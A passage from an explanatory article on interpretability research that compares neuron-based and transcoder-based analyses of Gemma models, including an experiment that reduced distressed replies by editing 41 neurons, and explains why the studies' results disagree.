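and has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with this mixture, compared with 0.73 with the first neuron alone. Here the transcoder found what the theory of superposition predicts, a concept stored on a combination of a few neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself uses such combinations.

Researchers don't always need units that each represent a single concept. In another experiment, the same team traced why Gemma 3 27B produced distressed replies after a user repeatedly rejected its answers, and selected 41 neurons whose descriptions fit this behavior. Reversing and enlarging those neurons' output weights cut the share of conversations rated as clearly distressed from 66% to 31% and left scores on two standard benchmarks unchanged.

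### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study selects neurons. Ameisen and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest activations, while Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on a particular answer. A large activation doesn't guarantee a large effect. A neuron with an activation of 10 matters less than one with an activation of 1 if later layers read only 1% of the first neuron's output vector but all of the second's. Arora and colleagues also point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not try their own gradient-based tracing on neurons.

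The studies also use different tests. A circuit for subject-verb agreement has to preserve only the contrast between a singular and a plural verb, and mean ablation keeps every other neuron at its average activation. A replacement for whole MLP layers has to support every prediction on ordinary text with all the weaker neurons set to zero. The weaker activations are individually small but together carry most of the layer's output. So 200 neurons can be enough for the agreement circuit, while the top neurons do badly at replacing whole layers without a correction.

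Depth and dictionary size explain some of the remaining differences. Ye and colleagues found that 41% of the neurons in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B had no transcoder feature with even a loosely similar output direction (a cosine of 0.3 or more). Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a match above 0.7 for 78% of the neurons, and for 93% with a larger dictionary. Ye and colleagues' transcoder had fewer than two features per neuron, too few to give every neuron one for each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four. Neuron features also become common only from about the middle of the model, so Ye and colleagues examined a layer where they were just beginning to appear.
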